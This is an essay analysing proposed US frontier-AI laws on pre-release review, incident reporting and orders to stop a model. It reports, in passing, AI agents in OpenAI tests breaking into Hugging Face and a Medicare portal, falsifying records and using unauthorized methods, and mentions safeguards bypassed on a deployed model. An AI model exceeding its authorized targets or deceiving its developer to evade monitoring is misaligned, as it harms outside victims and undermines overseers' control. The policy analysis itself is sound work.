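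Developers know their models best and can revise a threshold in a week. But they also pay for the safeguards that a strict threshold triggers, so they have a reason to prefer a loose one. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change to its framework. This requirement would make a weaker threshold public but would not stop a developer from adopting one.

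A government threshold would apply the same attacker assumption to every company, but it would go out of date. The Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements only once a year, which is slow compared with the trends AISI has measured.

A drafter can avoid much of this problem by putting the slow-changing parts in the statute. The statute could specify an attacker and a target, such as a criminal with $10,000 and no specialist training attacking a small water utility. The regulator would choose tests for that case and update them, and developers could add stricter thresholds.

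### Government access before release

The developer runs most of the tests, no matter who sets the threshold. Some proposals would give the government time to run its own tests before the model is released to the public.

President Trump's executive order of June 2 makes early government access to models voluntary. According to MeriTalk, developers can give agencies access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners, and the order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The American AI Security Act would require a review by the National Security Agency (NSA). A third approach is Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), which he introduced on July 21 without co-sponsors, according to AIP's bill-tracking page, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate blocked a proposal for a 45-day review in September.

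| Scheme | Time | What the reviewer looks for | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Advanced capabilities; details not public as of early August | The developer can go ahead |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, extendable by 30 | Serious cyber threats; help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | The developer can release |
| Warner's bill | At least 21 days | High performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health | The developer can release, because the NSA only gives advice |
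| FRONTIER Act (July text) | None | The developer's own report, due by the day of release | No review to wait for |

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. The exception for late reviews protects companies from indefinite delays, but it could also allow a dangerous model to be released because the NSA lacked the staff to review it in time.

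Thirty days is enough to test a model if the tests already exist. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range took 42.6 hours, so twelve runs in a row would take about three weeks, or less if testers do them in parallel. Building that range took AISI five months. A bill that sets a 30-day deadline should fund the tests well before the first model arrives.

The other bills could borrow one feature of Warner's bill, which would let operators of critical infrastructure and the companies that supply their systems use an NSA test-bed to see how a new model affects those systems before the model is released. This partly answers the complaint that reviews keep good tools from defenders. The bill would also give the NSA the model's weights, which creates another copy that could be stolen. Its penalty clause is badly written. A developer that fails to give access pays a fine for each day the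 model is available without the NSA's "voluntary" guidance, so fines could keep adding up while the NSA writes that guidance.

All of these reviews are timed to a model's release, which makes sense if the attacker is a future user. They would not have helped prevent the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, which happened while OpenAI was using its models internally. A drafter worried about escapes needs to write duties that start before the developer runs its first risky test.

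A review can also miss weaknesses that outsiders find later. In June the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, a model already in use. The Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) recounts. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

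Within weeks of announcing a voluntary scheme, the administration had therefore shown that it could also cut off a model by other means. In August five Democratic senators called this approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a statute, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They argued that sudden cutoffs would push customers toward Chinese open-weight models, which is a fair concern.

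Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to the White House accord of September 29. AP described its terms as covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of those terms gives the government time to test a model, and a company that breaks them faces no legal penalty.

### What developers must report

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. California requires an injury for two of them.

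| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Reportable without any harm |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable without any harm |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |

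Under both texts, the last item excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

The difference matters most for theft. A government agency can use a stolen model privately for months. Under SB 53, the developer would not have to report the theft to California unless it led to death or injury, and by then a warning would be much less useful. The federal wording is better because the theft is dangerous even before anyone is hurt.

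Both lists leave out people who misuse a model they can legitimately access. Neither text would have required a report on the GTG-1002 campaign. Nobody had stolen the weights or lost control of the model, and the known harm was far below the catastrophic threshold. The attackers had deceived the model, but the texts cover only deception by a model. This omission is serious because sponsors defend these laws by pointing to foreign hackers.

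A drafter could add a requirement that developers report within 72 hours of finding that their model helped someone get unauthorized access to the control systems of critical infrastructure. Lesser misuse could go into a periodic summary, since a large service may ban many accounts. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to send a summary of risks from internal use every three months, so a channel for such summaries would already exist.

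The federal bill would also let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but the Under Secretary would have to review only developers' reports, so a water utility that suspects an AI attack might never get an answer. Under Warner's bill, anyone could voluntarily report events that materially increase the danger to life, health, property or the environment, including near misses.

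Victims also need a way to identify the model behind an attack, and Hugging Face didn't have one. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Criminals won't label their agents because of guidelines, but the guidelines could help victims identify an agent that escaped from a company's test.

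### Two incidents and two clocks

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours after it learns enough facts to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Under both, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an authority such as the police.

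The dates below assume that both incidents were reportable and that each clock started when OpenAI identified the break-in.

| Incident | Break-in | OpenAI identified it | 72 hours | 15 days | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 | Published an account on July 21 |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | August 11 | August 14 | August 26 | Told Australia on September 10 |

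The Hugging Face incident was probably reportable under the federal bill as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the phrase. Nobody was hurt, so the only SB 53 clause that could apply is the one on deception, because the agents falsified records. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests meant to provoke deception shouldn't protect it. The conduct must also have shown materially increased catastrophic risk. There is a good case that it did, but OpenAI could dispute that. OpenAI could also say that it discovered the deception only when investigators read the transcripts, which would make the reporting deadline later.

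The federal reporting period might have started as early as July 5, when OpenAI's responders found the compromised server. If they had enough facts to believe that a model was responsible, the report was due by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A developer that hadn't yet identified the intruder would deny believing this. The law could remove that excuse by requiring a preliminary report when a model is one of the likely causes.

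The Medicare case is harder to classify. The agent was doing the research OpenAI had assigned, but used methods nobody had authorized. This counts as a loss of control if the term covers any serious departure from permitted conduct, but not if it means the developer can no longer stop the model. SB 53 almost certainly doesn't apply, because nobody was injured and the published accounts don't describe the agent deceiving OpenAI.

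The federal wording leaves less room for the 30 days that OpenAI says it spent checking the facts, because a developer can reasonably believe something before it has finished checking. The bill's civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, so a report 27 days late could cost up to $27 million.

A shorter reporting deadline would still have left most of the delay. Australia learned of the break-in after 84 days, and OpenAI didn't know about it for the first 54. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the total to 57 days, and a 15-day deadline to 69. To shorten the delay further, a law has to require developers to monitor what their agents do on outside systems.

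Even a prompt report might not have reached Australia. Under both texts, the ordinary report goes to a government office in Sacramento or Washington, and neither text requires the developer to notify any organization its model broke into. A drafter should add that duty, with the same deadline, because the victim has to change the passwords.

### Orders to stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has two stages:

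- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
- A final order needs a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing within the department, which then has 30 days to decide. Courts cannot consider whether the facts support a provisional order until there is a final one. A company could therefore lose the use of its main product for 45 days without a judge examining the evidence. If the Secretary let the order lapse, the courts might never examine that evidence. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can mean ten years in prison.

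The trigger is also loosely worded. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a kind of foreseeable risk. A "present" risk could therefore be any such risk that exists today, even if the harm is years away. A developer would reply that the word "imminent" must narrow the definition. The drafters should specify how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

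The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. It lists loss of control as an emergency, so it is aimed more directly at a model that nobody is directing. Roll Call puts the maximum fine for ignoring an order at $20 million a day. Companies would also have to maintain a way to shut their models down or face fines of up to $2 million a day. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

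Congress would need to reconcile the two bills before passing both. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to the section of the Act containing that procedure. Without that reference, a developer could ask a court to set aside a Homeland Security order based on such a risk.

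The same clause might have blocked June's export controls, though the administration could have argued that it was acting on some other ground.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal power to block the release of unsafe models, and companies would have been able to challenge a block in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). Cruz said the talks concerned biological or nuclear threats, so the power might not have covered hacking. The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

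Anthropic's draft bill also uses the courts. The most important choice in any court process is when the judge gets involved. Requiring a judge's approval first leaves the model running while the lawyers prepare, but if a judge reviews the order only afterwards, a mistaken order will already have done its damage. In other emergencies, federal judges can grant temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side, but these normally last no more than 14 days. A similar limit would suit a cyber emergency better than 45 days without review.

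### Does stopping the model stop the attack?

If attackers are using a model on the developer's own service, shutting it down cuts them all off at once, along with hospitals, utilities and security teams that depend on it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary limit an order to certain users, purposes or channels, but a narrow order isn't always possible in practice, as Anthropic found when it tried to exclude only foreign nationals.

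An order would rarely be fast enough to stop an attack already under way. The break-in at Hugging Face ended a week before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents. OpenAI could have halted the test after the June 27 alert but didn't. A kill-switch requirement should therefore specify who must stop a test and on what evidence.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the company, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His attempt to fast-track the bill failed on September 16, when Rand Paul objected.

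Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. Switching off the Anthropic model that published a malicious software package would not have removed the package from the systems that ran it.

Stolen weights are largely beyond the reach of an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would cover fine-tuned and merged versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind a foreign intelligence service running a stolen copy, and it probably would not bind a stranger who downloaded an open-weight model before the order and shares it independently.

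Once copies of a model are in use, the useful steps are to warn likely targets, fix the flaws the model can exploit, and ask hosting companies to take the copies down. An order can still stop the developer from publishing an improved version. The last good opportunity to intervene with an open-weight model is before release, which is a reason to make pre-release review compulsory for these models even if it stays voluntary for others.

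The delay an order can provide is also limited. A provisional order and a final order together last at most 135 days, about four and a half months. That is near the short end of AISI's estimated lag for open-weight models, so one of them might match the suspended model around the time of the first renewal. If the Secretary had acted because the model helped with cyber weapons, the developer could then argue that this help was publicly available and the order no longer had a legal basis.

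### The lack of an agreed measure

Paul objected to Kennedy's bill on the grounds that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Limiting the law to frontier developers would address most of his concern about doctors. His objection that Congress doesn't understand the technology well enough is stronger, because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model's hacking ability is.

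Plenty of evidence supports that objection. OpenAI's tests and AISI's gave opposite results on which of two models, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol, more often went beyond an authorized target. The board in Warner's bill would still have to work out which capabilities count as a serious risk. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators couldn't agree on who should run the tests.

Many of the duties don't depend on measuring a model's exact ability, though. A developer can report stolen weights, isolate its tests, read its logs and notify a victim without that measurement. A duty to test requires only that developers test under the same conditions. The regulator could name a set of tests and require results with the safeguards on and off, using a stated computing budget and enough attempts to estimate a success rate. It could then compare those results with reported incidents to learn which tests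 predict real attacks. A study committee would lack the data for this comparison unless developers were already reporting it.

Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. That is persuasive for reports and tests, which do little harm if they prove unnecessary. The case for further study is much stronger for a power to stop a model, since a mistake could shut down a product that millions of people use.

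Under the FRONTIER Act, if the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk, a final order must include an assessment that applies them. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary who publishes nothing has less to prove. The drafters should set a deadline for publishing the methods. They should also require a final order to be based on results from at least two independent testers, or on one tester's results together with a real incident.
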